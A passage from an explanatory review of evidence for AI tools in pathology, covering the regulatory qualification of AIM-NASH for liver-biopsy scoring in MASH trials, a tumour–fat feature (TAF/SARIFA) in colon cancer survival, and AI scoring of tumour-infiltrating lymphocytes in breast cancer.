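AIM-NASH also colours the parts of the slide where it detects each feature. These overlays help the reviewing pathologist find the relevant tissue, so PathAI tested them separately. For each of the four features and for artefacts on each stain, three liver pathologists judged 160 square frames, each half a millimetre wide. They decided whether the feature was present, whether the overlay had missed too much of it, and whether it had coloured too much other tissue. To pass, an overlay had to avoid each of these two errors often enough that the confidence interval for its success rate lay above 85%.

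All the overlays passed the test for colouring too much. The ballooning overlay failed the test for missing too much because, although its success rate was 87%, its interval started at 83.3%. Two of the pathologists had judged it successful in 96% and 94% of frames, and the third in only 72%. PathAI found that the third pathologist had counted a group of cells as ballooned that the other two and the model did not mark as ballooned. The failure may be due to that pathologist's unusual view of ballooning, but the study can't rule out that the other two and the model missed those cells.

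The European Medicines Agency concluded that the study had formally failed. It accepted the overlays anyway, because they are only an aid to the pathologist, who also reads the slide.

Two features of the design made the test easier. PathAI used the model's heatmaps to pre-select frames, and a pathologist who couldn't see the overlays then chose among them, so tissue that the model had wholly overlooked may have been less likely to enter the study. The test also allowed an overlay to overestimate a feature by up to 20% of the frame's area, which was generous for ballooning because a ballooned cell 0.035 mm across covers only about 0.4% of a frame. Taken literally, the rule would pass an overlay that wrongly marked 50 cells. PathAI acknowledged that pathologists normally count ballooned cells and spots of inflammation and don't measure their area.

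In the next study, pathologists who used the overlays rated them useful or very useful 35% to 44% of the time, depending on the feature, and were neutral 40% to 50% of the time.

### The tool with a pathologist in charge

For its last and largest study, the "clinical validation", PathAI used 1,501 biopsies from three trials, two of which had also supplied slides for the accuracy study. Six experts reviewed the tool's scores, producing one final assisted reading per biopsy. Eight other pathologists read the biopsies without the tool, with at least three reading each one. The reference standard again came from two experts and a tiebreaker.

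If a reviewer's score was within one grade of the tool's, the tool's score stood. If they differed by two or more grades, a second pathologist read the slide. PathAI also ran the tool without a reviewer. The table shows each method's agreement with the panel, measured by kappa.

| Feature | Tool and pathologist | Tool alone | Individual readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.674 |
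| Lobular inflammation | 0.419 | 0.416 | 0.297 |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.562 | 0.414 |
| Fibrosis | 0.653 | 0.636 | 0.645 |

The assisted readings were superior for inflammation and ballooning and non-inferior for steatosis and fibrosis. They remained non-inferior for all four features even when PathAI filled in missing scores in the way least favourable to the tool.

The tool was not superior to individual readers on inflammation in the accuracy study. It became superior in the second study because the readers' kappa fell from 0.402 to 0.297, while the tool's stayed nearly the same. PathAI attributed the drop to the larger and more varied set of biopsies, and the agency accepted that explanation.

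Reviewing the scores made almost no difference, as expected under the rule. Pathologists and the tool differed by one grade in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two grades in less than 2%, so the tool's score stood in most disagreements. PathAI designed the rule to keep individual pathologists' habits out of the results, and it probably does. But a difference of one fibrosis stage also separates a responder from a non-responder, so the reviewer has little control over the errors that matter most to a trial.

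The same rule explains why pathologists who used the tool agreed so closely. On fewer than 80 slides that several of them reviewed, the kappa between any two was at least 0.906. Without the tool, it ranged from −0.047 to 0.735. Because the reviewers started from the same scores from the tool and could seldom change them, the high kappas mostly reflect those shared scores.

The European Medicines Agency advised drug companies to run two analyses of the slides that reviewers reject, one with the tool's scores and one with the pathologists', to see whether the drug's apparent effect changes.

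### The direction of the errors

Kappa doesn't show whether a tool tends to score too high or too low, so the agency asked PathAI for rates of positive and negative agreement, and then for a breakdown by fibrosis stage. PathAI replied with counts for the 1,429 biopsies that had both a panel score and an assisted score.

| Panel's stage | Assisted: 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
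| 1 | 34 | 59 | 62 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 70 | 177 | 128 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 55 | 444 | 54 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 61 | 242 |

The assisted readings and the individual readers had almost the same kappa for fibrosis, but their errors differed. When the panel chose stage 1, the assisted readings matched it 34.7% of the time, compared with 60.0% for individual readers. When the panel chose stage 3, the assisted readings matched it more often, 79.4% of the time compared with 66.7%. That was partly because the assisted readings were more often stage 3 even when the panel chose another stage (23% of those biopsies, compared with 14% for individual readers).

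This affects who enters a trial that admits stages 2 and 3. Of these biopsies, 943 would be eligible by the panel's staging and 944 by the assisted readings, but only 804 by both. Using the assisted readings would have let in 140 that the panel excluded, more than half of which the panel had put at stage 1, and kept out 139 that the panel accepted. Some of these disagreements may be the panel's mistakes. A planned comparison on telling stages 0 and 1 from the rest also failed. The difference in kappa was −0.042, and the lower end of its interval was −0.129.

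PathAI then used pairs of biopsies from 353 patients in two trials to check whether this would distort the measured effect of treatment. Both assisted and individual readers tended to find improved fibrosis in more patients than the panel did. The agency saw no relevant difference between the two methods, but left open whether the pattern of errors at stages 1 and 3 was systematic or due to chance.

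### Reanalysing completed trials

PathAI also ran the tool on slides from completed trials to see whether the trials' conclusions would change. No pathologist reviewed the tool's scores, so this analysis didn't test the procedure that regulators later qualified, which includes that review.

In an early trial of resmetirom, which later became the first approved MASH drug, the tool's results and the central reader's led to the same conclusions. MASH had resolved in 26% of treated patients and 7% of those on placebo according to the tool, and in 25% and 6% according to the central reader. In a larger resmetirom trial, the tool recorded lower response rates in both the treated and placebo groups, but the drug still had a clear effect. In a trial of semaglutide, the tool showed a more regular increase in response with dose, but smaller effects at the lower doses. In a trial of pegbelfermin, the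 benefit was statistically significant only when measured by the tool.

Iyer and colleagues reanalysed ATLAS, a trial that had missed its main goal. Among patients who took a combination of two drugs, fibrosis improved without MASH getting worse in 27% according to the tool and 19% according to the central reader. The tool also found more responders on placebo, so it didn't show a larger treatment effect. The odds ratio between treatment and placebo was 2.2 with either method, and neither result was statistically significant.

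The European Medicines Agency found these reanalyses reassuring because the results moved in both directions, which is evidence against a general bias in favour of drugs. However, the reanalyses can't show which reading is correct. Lower response rates in both groups could mean that the tool records fewer false responders or that it misses real ones. Turning a negative trial into a positive one is an improvement only if the drug works. PathAI's *A New Path Forward* says that WAYFIND, a trial in patients with cirrhosis, would have met its main goal with the tool's assistance. PathAI sells the tool, and its claim also doesn't show which reading is correct.

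Evidence on disease progression could help settle which readings are better, but little exists for the qualified tool. Iyer and colleagues found the strongest associations for the continuous fibrosis score, whereas regulators qualified the version that reports whole stages. Among patients who already had cirrhosis, the whole-stage score predicted liver-related complications with an AUC of 0.54 and an interval from 0.47 to 0.59, which includes 0.5, the value expected by chance. Most of these patients would be at stage 4, so a whole-stage score could hardly separate them. The patients also came from two trials that had supplied slides for training the model. The training didn't use their outcomes, but the model may score those slides better than unfamiliar ones.

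### What the regulators qualified

On December 8, 2025, the FDA qualified AIM-NASH, the first AI tool in its programme for drug development tools. It based the decision on evidence that readings assisted by the tool were about as close to an expert consensus as individual pathologists' readings were. The qualification covers only clinical trials. A pathologist must look at both the whole slide and the tool's output, decide whether to accept the scores, and take full responsibility for the final reading. According to PathAI, drug companies can use the tool in trials without having the FDA review its validation again, but the tool is not for diagnosing patients.

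The European qualification has similar limits. It covers only the locked version of the model, when used to select patients and assess results in phase 2 and 3 trials. A major change to the model may require a new qualification. The European Medicines Agency also wants developers to monitor the model, because its performance can decline as slides, scanners and patients change.

Both regulators accepted agreement as evidence because the trial endpoint is itself a set of histology scores. If a trial defines success as a fall of one fibrosis stage on a pathologist's scale, a new way of reading that scale has to give much the same answers as the accepted one. This reasoning is sound for a measuring tool but wouldn't support a claim that the tool forecasts liver failure. The title of PathAI's original request to the FDA, the 2020 *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)*, describes the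 model's scores as a "Histologic-based Surrogate Endpoint", which sounds like a broader role. The European qualification instead calls the tool an aid to a single pathologist, and excludes its use for deciding whether a patient has reached cirrhosis when that is the trial's final endpoint.

### A substitute for liver failure and death

A surrogate endpoint is a result that stands in for the outcome patients care about. MASH progresses slowly, so trials use biopsy results as surrogates rather than wait years for enough patients to develop liver failure or die. *EMA says it will consider conditional approval for NASH drugs* (Wonder, 2024) reports that the European regulator will consider conditional approval based on such intermediate results.

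One objection is that measuring a poor substitute for patient outcomes more precisely doesn't help patients. This matters for AIM-NASH because its advantage over individual readers is in scoring ballooning and inflammation. A 2015 study by Angulo and colleagues, which the European Medicines Agency cites, found that fibrosis was the only histologic feature associated with long-term outcomes in fatty liver disease. The agency saw practically no "net gain" from using the tool to score fibrosis.

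Another study on the agency's list gives the endpoint some support. Brunt and colleagues (2019) found that improvement in the other features was associated with improvement in fibrosis, so ballooning and inflammation may be early signs of a change that matters later. But this association doesn't show that a drug that reduces ballooning will prevent liver failure, and a histology score doesn't measure a drug's harms. According to *Patients with NASH Response to EMA and FDA*, the FDA declined to approve obeticholic acid because it judged that the benefits did not outweigh the risks. One of the trials that supplied slides for AIM-NASH's validation had tested this drug.

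Specialists also disagree about how good the biopsy scores are. In *The Asian Pacific Association of the Study of the Liver expert survey*, Elangovan, Akbary and colleagues (2026) asked 23 liver doctors and 13 pathologists whether whole fibrosis stages are a suboptimal way to track changes in trials. Twenty-one of the liver doctors agreed, but only four of the pathologists did. The sample was small and one author works for a company that sells AI for liver histology, but the gap between the two groups is large. A panel of only pathologists may therefore have more confidence in the scale than the doctors who treat the patients.

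## Testing a pathologist-scored feature against survival

AIM-NASH had an established scale to match, whereas TAF was new to pathologists. To find out whether TAF matters to patients, L'Imperio and colleagues compared pathologists' TAF scores with survival at a hospital in Monza, Italy, whose slides were not used to develop the model.

### The Monza study

The team started with 371 consecutive colorectal cancers from 2013 to 2015. They excluded 91 at stage I or IV, 11 treated before surgery, and 11 that were recurrences, were rectal cancers or lacked clinical data. This left 258 colon cancers, 119 at stage II and 139 at stage III. At these stages, a better forecast could help doctors decide who should have chemotherapy and for how long.

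Two pathologists, with 8 and 12 years' experience of gut pathology, studied the example patches from the discovery study and further images at several magnifications. They also used some archived cases from the hospital to align their scoring. For the study, each examined every slide containing tumour under a microscope, without knowing the patient's outcome, and graded TAF as absent, unifocal (in one place), multifocal or widespread. Their independent grades matched in 72% of cases, or 90% when the only distinction was between widespread TAF and anything less. They settled their disagreements together.

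By December 2021, 123 patients had died, 36 of them from the cancer, according to their records. The table shows hazard ratios adjusted for stage, with 95% confidence intervals. Overall survival counts deaths from any cause, and disease-specific survival counts only deaths from the cancer.

| Final TAF grade | Patients | Overall survival | Disease-specific survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 138 | 1 (reference) | 1 (reference) |
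| Unifocal | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Multifocal | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |
| Multifocal or widespread, against the rest | 94 | 1.55 (1.07–2.25) | 1.86 (0.95–3.62) |

After four years, 34 of the 63 patients with widespread TAF had died (54%), compared with 60 of the other 195 (31%).

The last row is the main planned analysis. The paper's abstract describes it as presence against absence of TAF, but the comparison group includes the 26 patients with a single focus. The result was significant for overall survival but not for disease-specific survival (P = .07), probably because so few patients died of the cancer. The test statistic to expect from such a comparison is roughly

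z = ln(HR) × √[d p(1 − p)]

where HR is the hazard ratio, d is the number of deaths and p is the share of patients with the feature. A result is significant if z exceeds 1.96. With 36 deaths, a share of 0.36 and a hazard ratio of 1.86, z is 1.79, which gives the published P value. So even if the true hazard ratio is 1.86, a study with 36 cancer deaths will reach significance less than half the time. It would need about 88 for an 80% chance. The team had planned for a hazard ratio of 2.5, which is easier to detect.

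### Choosing the cut-off

All of the excess risk in Monza was among patients with widespread TAF. The planned cut-off combined these 63 patients with 31 whose risk was no higher than that of patients without TAF, which is why its hazard ratio is lower.

L'Imperio and colleagues call the association "quantity-dependent", but the data are consistent with either a steady rise in risk across the grades or a rise only at the highest grade. The hazard ratios of 0.91 for unifocal TAF, 1.00 for multifocal TAF and 1.87 for the highest grade suggest the second pattern. If risk rose by the same factor at each grade to reach 1.87, the ratios would be 1.23 for unifocal and 1.52 for multifocal TAF, and both values are well inside the confidence intervals. Grading errors could also hide a steady rise. The pathologists disagreed on 28% of cases, and nearly two thirds of those disagreements were among the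 lower three grades. Mixing up these grades makes their hazard ratios more alike.

The pathologists agreed best on widespread TAF, but that was not the cut-off planned for the main analysis. Picking a cut-off after seeing the survival results tends to exaggerate its effect. Four grades allow three cut-offs. If TAF had nothing to do with survival, each cut-off would still have a 5% chance of giving a significant result, so the chance that at least one did could be up to 15%. A crude correction is to multiply the P value by three. After this correction, the overall-survival result for widespread TAF remains significant (.004 becomes .012), but the disease-specific result does not (.03 becomes .09).

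The team had also planned to analyse the grades separately, based on pilot data from 200 cases. The paper doesn't identify those cases. If any of them were among the 258, the pattern was tested partly on the same patients in whom it was first seen. A new study should specify widespread TAF as its cut-off in advance.

### Whose scores, and which deaths

The hazard ratios are based on grades that two pathologists reached after discussion. A hospital where one pathologist reads each case would have more grading errors, which weaken the association with survival. Suppose 50 of 200 patients truly have widespread TAF and die at twice the rate of the others. If a pathologist working alone finds 40 of them and wrongly adds 8 other patients, the hazard ratio between the patients graded as widespread and the rest will be about 1.7 instead of 2. That loss is tolerable, but the pathologists in Monza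 had trained together, and pathologists who had not might differ more.

The causes of death are harder to explain, because a pattern in the tumour should not double the rate of unrelated deaths. In the first two years, 15 patients with widespread TAF (24%) died of something other than the cancer, according to their records, compared with 24 of the 195 other patients (12%). Another 10 patients with widespread TAF died of the cancer.

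Some of those deaths were probably due to the cancer. The team counted a death as cancer-related only if the records documented spread or progression around that time, and they warn that this may have missed some. Others may have been complications of surgery, which could be more common when a tumour is advanced. The team did not exclude early deaths in Monza, whereas one study of a similar feature left out patients who died within a month of surgery, and another left out those who died within three months. Age doesn't seem to be the explanation, because the hazard ratio for overall survival was still 1.79 after the team adjusted for age and several other factors.

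### A similar pattern found by eye

The pathologists in Monza read glass slides, and the paper does not report running the model on them. The results therefore show that a pattern people learned from the model's examples is associated with survival, but not that the pathologists and the model would rank patients in the same order. The rankings may well differ, because the model measured TAF as a percentage of tumour patches, while the pathologists judged how many places it occurred in. A small tumour with one large focus could score high on the model's measure and still count as unifocal. Scanning the Monza slides and running the model on them would show whether the rankings match.

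The best evidence so far comes from a feature that pathologists found without a computer. During routine work, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had noticed that some aggressive tumours grow into fat without provoking a reaction in the surrounding tissue. In *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)*, Martin, Grosser and colleagues (2021) defined the pattern as a tumour gland, or a cluster of at least five tumour cells, that directly touches fat cells at the tumour's advancing edge, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation between them. A case with even one such area is SARIFA-positive. The team chose this rule so that readers wouldn't have to estimate an amount. The five-cell minimum distinguishes SARIFA from tumour budding. A reading took 21 seconds on average.

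The paper on TAF had appeared a few months earlier, and Martin and colleagues recognised most of its example images as SARIFA. In 2024, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, a team that included developers of both features, checked this patch by patch in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interactions as a biomarker*. They found SARIFA in 117 of 175 published TAF patches (67%), including all 25 of the patches most typical of TAF, and in none of 125 patches without TAF. In the TAF patches without SARIFA, a strip of stroma or inflammation often separated the tumour from the fat, or only mucus from the tumour touched it. A few had no tumour next to the fat, only inflammatory cells or nerve tissue that resembled tumour.

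SARIFA is thus close to a stricter version of TAF. Nine of the ten images that L'Imperio and colleagues published to illustrate TAF showed SARIFA, so these examples were a stricter selection than the computer's group. The Monza pathologists may have learned a concept closer to direct contact than the one the computer measured.

Reitsam and colleagues also tested whether nearness to fat matters without contact. Among 138 SARIFA-negative American patients, the 45 with TAF did not differ significantly in survival from the other 93. The team suggests that direct contact may drive the poor prognosis. However, overall survival was somewhat shorter with TAF (P = .22), and with small groups and a median follow-up of only about two years in this cohort, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

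One study compares pathologists' readings with a survival model's scores on the same patients, although it used a different model. Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, found that in 196 American cases the model gave higher risk scores to tumours in which pathologists had seen TAF, and to those in which they had seen SARIFA. In a larger set of 349 cases, SARIFA, depth of invasion and lymph node status together explained 30% of the variance in the scores. The model evidently responds to tumours that invade fat, but SARIFA alone leaves most of the variation in its scores unexplained.

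### Adjusting for what doctors already know

Tumours usually have to grow through the bowel wall before they reach much fat, so a feature of this kind will be more common in advanced cancers. That alone can make it appear to raise the risk of death. Suppose a feature occurs in 60 of 100 patients with stage III cancer and 20 of 100 with stage II, and that 30% of stage III patients and 10% of stage II patients die, whether or not they have the feature. Of the 80 patients with the feature, 20 will die (25%), as will 20 of the 120 without it (17%). The feature appears to raise the risk by half, although it makes no difference within either stage.

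Cox regression, the usual method for survival data, deals with this by estimating several effects at once:

death rate = h₀(t) × e^(β₁ × stage + β₂ × feature)

where h₀(t) is the death rate over time in patients with stage II cancer and no feature, and stage and feature are each 0 or 1. The adjusted hazard ratio, e^β₂, compares patients with and without the feature at the same stage.

Two large studies of SARIFA show how much adjustment can matter. *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA), tumour immune microenvironment, and survival* (Tapiainen, Sirniö and colleagues, 2025) included two groups of Finnish patients. *Stroma areactive invasion front areas (SARIFA) in 1,298 pT3/pT4 colorectal cancers* (Foersch, Harb and colleagues, 2025) included patients from three German hospitals whose tumours had all grown through the muscle of the bowel wall. The table shows hazard ratios for death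 from the cancer.

| Study | Patients | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapiainen and colleagues, central Finland | 1,063 | 3.56 | 1.75 |
| Tapiainen and colleagues, Oulu | 771 | 3.72 | 2.09 |
| Foersch and colleagues | 1,298 | 3.72 | 1.73 |

In the central Finnish group, 74% of SARIFA-positive patients had stage III or IV cancer, compared with 34% of SARIFA-negative patients. Much of what SARIFA seemed to predict could therefore already be predicted from the recorded stage. For a doctor who knows the stage, the adjusted ratios are the relevant ones. They might understate SARIFA's biological role, because if contact with fat helps a tumour spread to the lymph nodes, adjusting for lymph node spread removes part of that effect.

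In Monza, restricting the study to stages II and III had already removed the largest differences. Adjusting further for age, sex, tumour grade, tumour type, invasion of small vessels and location in the colon changed the hazard ratios for widespread TAF only slightly, from 1.87 to 1.79 for overall survival and from 2.29 to 2.19 for disease-specific survival. The disease-specific result is fragile because its interval, 1.01 to 4.75, barely excludes 1. That model also estimated about ten effects from only 36 deaths, while a common rule of thumb is ten deaths per effect.

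The adjustment also left out mismatch-repair status, which was missing for 173 of the 258 patients (67%). Mismatch repair corrects errors made when cells copy their DNA, and early-stage colon cancers that lack it tend to have a better prognosis. If they also tended to lack TAF, this could explain part of the association. The Finnish results make that less likely, because 14% to 17% of tumours lacked mismatch repair whether or not they were SARIFA-positive, so it can't account for much of the difference between the two groups. The adjusted Finnish ratios also account for mismatch repair and for BRAF, a gene whose mutations can affect prognosis.

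Finer differences in how far the tumour had grown are a bigger concern. The Monza analysis distinguished only between stages II and III, although 17 of the stage II cancers had penetrated the outer surface of the bowel or reached other organs, which usually means a worse outlook. It also didn't adjust for tumour budding. SARIFA is more common in tumours with either characteristic, and TAF may be too. Studies disagree about how budding and SARIFA compare. In the German patients, the adjusted hazard ratio was 4.08 for the highest grade of budding, compared with 1.73 for SARIFA. In the Finnish patients, budding was no longer significant once the analysis included SARIFA and the other factors.

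Even a well-adjusted hazard ratio doesn't show how much a feature improves a forecast. Of the 94 patients in Monza who died within four years, 60 did not have widespread TAF. Wulczyn and colleagues ran a more informative test by adding their model's score to the usual clinical features. The AUC for five-year survival rose by 0.055 to 0.733 in the older cases, and by 0.038 to 0.721 in the newer ones. The Monza paper doesn't include this comparison for the pathologists' grades.

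### The pooled evidence

Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (July 2026) combined the adjusted results of six SARIFA studies in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*. The pooled hazard ratio was 1.77 for death from the cancer (interval 1.55 to 2.01, 5,932 patients) and 1.53 for death from any cause (1.39 to 1.68, 4,545 patients). The ratio for death from any cause should be lower, because it includes deaths unrelated to the tumour. If cancer causes 60% of the deaths among SARIFA-negative patients, and SARIFA multiplies only those by 1.77, the overall ratio will be 0.6 × 1.77 + 0.4, or 1.46.

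The results were similar across cohorts, and readers agreed well, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.917. The highest value comes from two pathologists who read 150 of the German cases. The Finnish team tested eight readers, five of them researchers rather than pathologists, on 30 cases and found a mean kappa of 0.80. The Finnish result is a better guide to how well a wider group would agree, though it is based on few cases.

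One reason for caution is that SARIFA's developers include two of the meta-analysis's four authors and authors of four of the six studies. The meta-analysis team also did not register its plan in advance. All six studies were retrospective, so researchers scored old slides from patients whose outcomes were already on record. The studies also adjusted for different factors. But the Finnish and German studies in the table above came from other groups, and their adjusted ratios are close to the pooled one, so the association is unlikely to depend on its discoverers' enthusiasm.

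A second meta-analysis, *The Association of SARIFA with Poor Prognosis and Aggressive Tumor Phenotypes* (Lao, Tian and Guan, 2026), had a registered plan and reached almost the same result, a hazard ratio of 1.48 for overall survival in colorectal cancer. There are so few studies that the two analyses share many of them, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Lao and colleagues rated the certainty of the survival evidence as moderate and noted that all 14 studies came from Europe, nine of them from Germany.

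They also concluded that adjustment made little difference, because the pooled ratio across all cancers was 1.52 in studies that adjusted and 1.57 in studies that did not. But those two ratios come from different patients. When the same Finnish patients were analyzed both ways, adjustment lowered the ratio for overall survival from 2.05 to 1.58 in one group and from 1.83 to 1.48 in the other.

Neither analysis tests TAF directly. Reitsam and colleagues searched for studies using the term SARIFA, and their pooled figures don't include the Monza results. The SARIFA evidence makes it more plausible that tumour touching fat is a bad sign, but it can't confirm that the Monza grades would work elsewhere.

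### One focus or many

The two features imply different prognoses for a patient with a single focus. Under the SARIFA rule, one spot of direct contact is enough to put the patient in the high-risk group, but in Monza, patients with a single focus of TAF did no worse than patients with none.

This could be due to chance, because only 26 patients in Monza had unifocal TAF, and the confidence interval for their overall survival, 0.46 to 1.78, includes the pooled SARIFA ratio of 1.53. The definitions could also explain it, because TAF, unlike SARIFA, doesn't require direct contact. If survival depends on contact, some of the 26 patients may have had a harmless kind of TAF.

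It is also possible that single foci are harmless and that the SARIFA studies couldn't detect this because few of their positive patients had only one. Martin and colleagues found that SARIFA areas were usually much larger than the minimum. In a separate group of patients with cancer in their lymph nodes, 21 of the 29 positive cases had SARIFA on more than half of their tumour slides. If such extensive cases carried the Monza hazard ratio of 1.87 and the remaining 28% carried no extra risk, the ratio for all SARIFA-positive patients would be about 0.72 × 1.87 + 0.28, or 1.6, which is close to the pooled value. A strong average result for SARIFA therefore doesn't show that a single focus predicts worse survival.

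The choice of rule also affects how many slides a pathologist needs to examine, because more tissue gives more chances to find a single spot. Among the German tumours that had grown into the fat but no further, 31% were positive when only one slide was available and 38% when there were two or more. The Finnish team found less of a problem: the slide with the deepest invasion gave the same answer as all the available slides in 29 of 30 cases. A rule based on widespread involvement would depend less on finding a single spot, but pathologists would need a definition of "widespread" that works for any number of slides.

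The existing SARIFA studies can't settle the matter because they recorded only whether SARIFA was present, and Foersch and colleagues list the number and distribution of foci as a question for future work. The most direct test would record both contact and extent in the same patients. The slides of the 57 Monza patients with unifocal or multifocal TAF would be an easy place to start, although a convincing answer will need many more patients.

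## Why agreement with pathologists and prediction of outcome can differ

Breast cancer researchers have compared pathologists' and software's scores as predictors of survival in thousands of patients from randomised trials. The scores measured tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes (TILs), the immune cells within a tumour. Pathologists and software often gave the same tumour quite different scores, yet both sets of scores were associated with survival. The Monza study did not make this comparison for TAF scores.

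Pathologists score TILs by estimating how much of the stroma, the supporting tissue around the tumour cells, is covered by immune cells. Patients with more TILs tend to do better, so a useful TIL score has a hazard ratio below 1. The link is clearest in triple-negative breast cancer, which lacks both hormone receptors and HER2, the usual targets for drugs.

### CATALINA

CATALINA, published in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2026, tested two existing AI systems that together produce five TIL scores. The researchers ran locked versions without access to the pathologists' scores or the patients' outcomes. On 220 slides from an earlier study of pathologists' consistency, the AI scores correlated only weakly to moderately with the mean pathologist score (0.375 to 0.473).

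The team then studied 1,356 patients with early triple-negative cancer from seven trials. The outcome was invasive disease-free survival, the time until an invasive cancer appears or the patient dies. After adjustment for clinical factors such as age and tumour size, the hazard ratio was 0.73 for the pathologists' score (interval 0.66 to 0.82) and 0.80 for one of the AI scores, the percentage of lymphocytes (0.73 to 0.89). Either score improved on a forecast from clinical factors alone. But none of the AI scores added anything statistically significant once the analysis included the pathologists' score.

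The five scores may still add a little to the pathologists' score. An earlier conference abstract, in SABCS's *Poster Spotlight 11*, gives the adjusted results for all five. For distant disease-free survival, which counts spread to other organs and deaths, their hazard ratios ranged from 0.86 to 0.95 once the pathologists' score was included. The pathologists' score kept a hazard ratio of 0.77 in the same analysis, with a P value below .001. The lowest of the five hazard ratios, for the percentage of lymphocytes, had a P value of .012 and was reported as significant. Multiplying that P value by five to allow for the five scores gives .06. The final analysis did correct for multiple testing, which may explain why the result changed.

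Patients whose pathologist and AI scores conflicted are especially informative. In the abstract, a pathologist's score was high if it was 30% or more, and an AI score was high if it was in the top quarter. The table shows the estimated share of patients who were alive without distant spread after five years.

| | Pathologist: high | Pathologist: low |
|---|---|---|
| AI: high | 82% | 67% |
| AI: low | 78% | 66% |

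The result differs by 12 to 15 percentage points between the pathologist's columns and by 1 to 4 between the AI's rows. The comparison somewhat favours the pathologists, because earlier research had validated their cut-off, while the AI's was a percentile. However, the adjusted hazard ratios, which don't depend on cut-offs, show the same pattern.

### APHINITY and the ten-model comparison

The APHINITY trial randomly assigned patients with early HER2-positive breast cancer to receive either pertuzumab or a placebo, in addition to chemotherapy and trastuzumab. Pertuzumab and trastuzumab both target HER2. A 2026 analysis of 4,262 slides, summarised in EMJ's *AI Lymphocyte Scoring Refines Breast Cancer Prognosis*, compared pathologists with AI and with conventional image-analysis software.

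The pathologists agreed well with one another, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.84. The Dutch site oncologie.nu, which covered an earlier presentation of the results, reports an ICC of only 0.37 between the pathologists and the AI. When each method divided patients at its 75th percentile, the pathologists and the AI put 81.7% of patients in the same group. However, if each method classes a quarter of tumours as high, they would agree on 62.5% by chance alone, so kappa would be about 0.51. More than a third of the tumours classed as high by one method would be classed as low by the other.

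All the methods were still prognostic, and TILs also helped predict who benefited from pertuzumab. The hazard ratio for pertuzumab against placebo was 0.36 among patients with high pathologist scores and 0.84 among the rest. Salgado, Lara Gonzalez and colleagues report a similar ratio of 0.46 for patients with high AI scores in the conference abstract. Two scoring methods can thus support the same conclusion about a group but give different results for many of the people in it, which matters if a doctor uses one of them to choose a drug.

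According to the abstract, AI scoring also identified 253 more patients with cancer in their lymph nodes who would benefit from pertuzumab. Pathologists gave high scores to 562 of the 2,573 patients with cancer in their lymph nodes, and AI gave high scores to 625. If 253 of those 625 were new, both methods scored 372 patients high, and 190 had high scores only from pathologists. Accepting a high score from either method will always increase the number of patients selected, and picking 24% of patients at random, the same share that AI scored high, would have added nearly 490.

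The important question is whether pertuzumab works in the added patients, and the journal analysis gives some evidence that it does. The AI moved 120 of 1,035 node-positive tumours from low to high, and the gap between pertuzumab and placebo was wider in these patients than in those classified as low by both methods. This is encouraging, but 120 patients divided between two treatments is a small sample, and a fair test would also look at patients whom the AI moved from high to low.

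An earlier study found that agreement with pathologists was a poor guide to which models were prognostic. Martínez Vidal, Tsiknakis and colleagues (2024), in *The analytical and clinical validity of AI algorithms to score TILs*, ran ten models on slides from 215 Swedish women with triple-negative cancer. Correlations with the pathologists ranged from 0.63 to 0.73. The model with the lowest correlation, a simple one trained on ten slides, was significantly associated with invasive disease-free survival (P = .003), while a model with a correlation of 0.70 was not (P = .099). Eight of the ten models were significant after adjustment for clinical factors. The team attributes this to the immune response being such a robust marker that even a crude count can detect it.

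These results do not show that the simple model predicted outcome better. Its hazard ratio was 0.96 per percentage point of TILs, compared with 0.98 for both the other model and the pathologists, but the models use different scales. A model that always gave half the pathologists' score would contain the same information and have a hazard ratio of 0.98², or about 0.96. With only 215 patients, two equally good models could also easily produce P values of .003 and .099.

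### How far one correlation limits another

A model's scores can correlate with a pathologist's scores, and the pathologist's scores with patient outcomes, without the model's scores correlating with outcomes. The first two correlations guarantee the third only when they are very high.

To see why, take one score for every patient, subtract the average, and treat the resulting list of numbers as an arrow in a space with one dimension per patient. The correlation between two scores is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Three arrows, for the model, the pathologist and the outcome, mark the corners of a triangle on a sphere. Cook (2019), in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive*, applies the law of cosines for such triangles:

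cos C = cos A cos B + sin A sin B cos γ

Here A is the angle between model and pathologist, B the angle between pathologist and outcome, and C the angle between model and outcome. γ is the angle of the triangle at the pathologist's corner. Writing a, b and c for the three correlations, and using sin A = √(1 − a²), gives

c = ab + √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)] × cos γ

Since cos γ can be anything from −1 to 1, c must lie within

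ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

Suppose two tumor-infiltrating lymphocyte (TIL) scores each have a correlation of 0.3 with survival. Their correlation with each other can be anywhere from −0.82 to 1, which is 0.3² ± (1 − 0.3²). Two scores can therefore both predict survival and hardly agree with each other.

Suppose a model's score has a correlation of 0.9 with the pathologist's score, which has a correlation of 0.3 with outcome. The model's correlation with outcome can then be anywhere within √(0.19 × 0.91), or 0.42, of the product of those two correlations, 0.27. That gives a range of −0.15 to 0.69, so the model could be useless for predicting outcome, or its correlation with outcome could be more than twice the pathologist's. R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* explains that the sign is certain only if the squares of the two known correlations add up to more than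 1. Here they add up to 0.90, and the model's correlation with the pathologist's score would have to exceed about 0.95 to guarantee a positive correlation with outcome.

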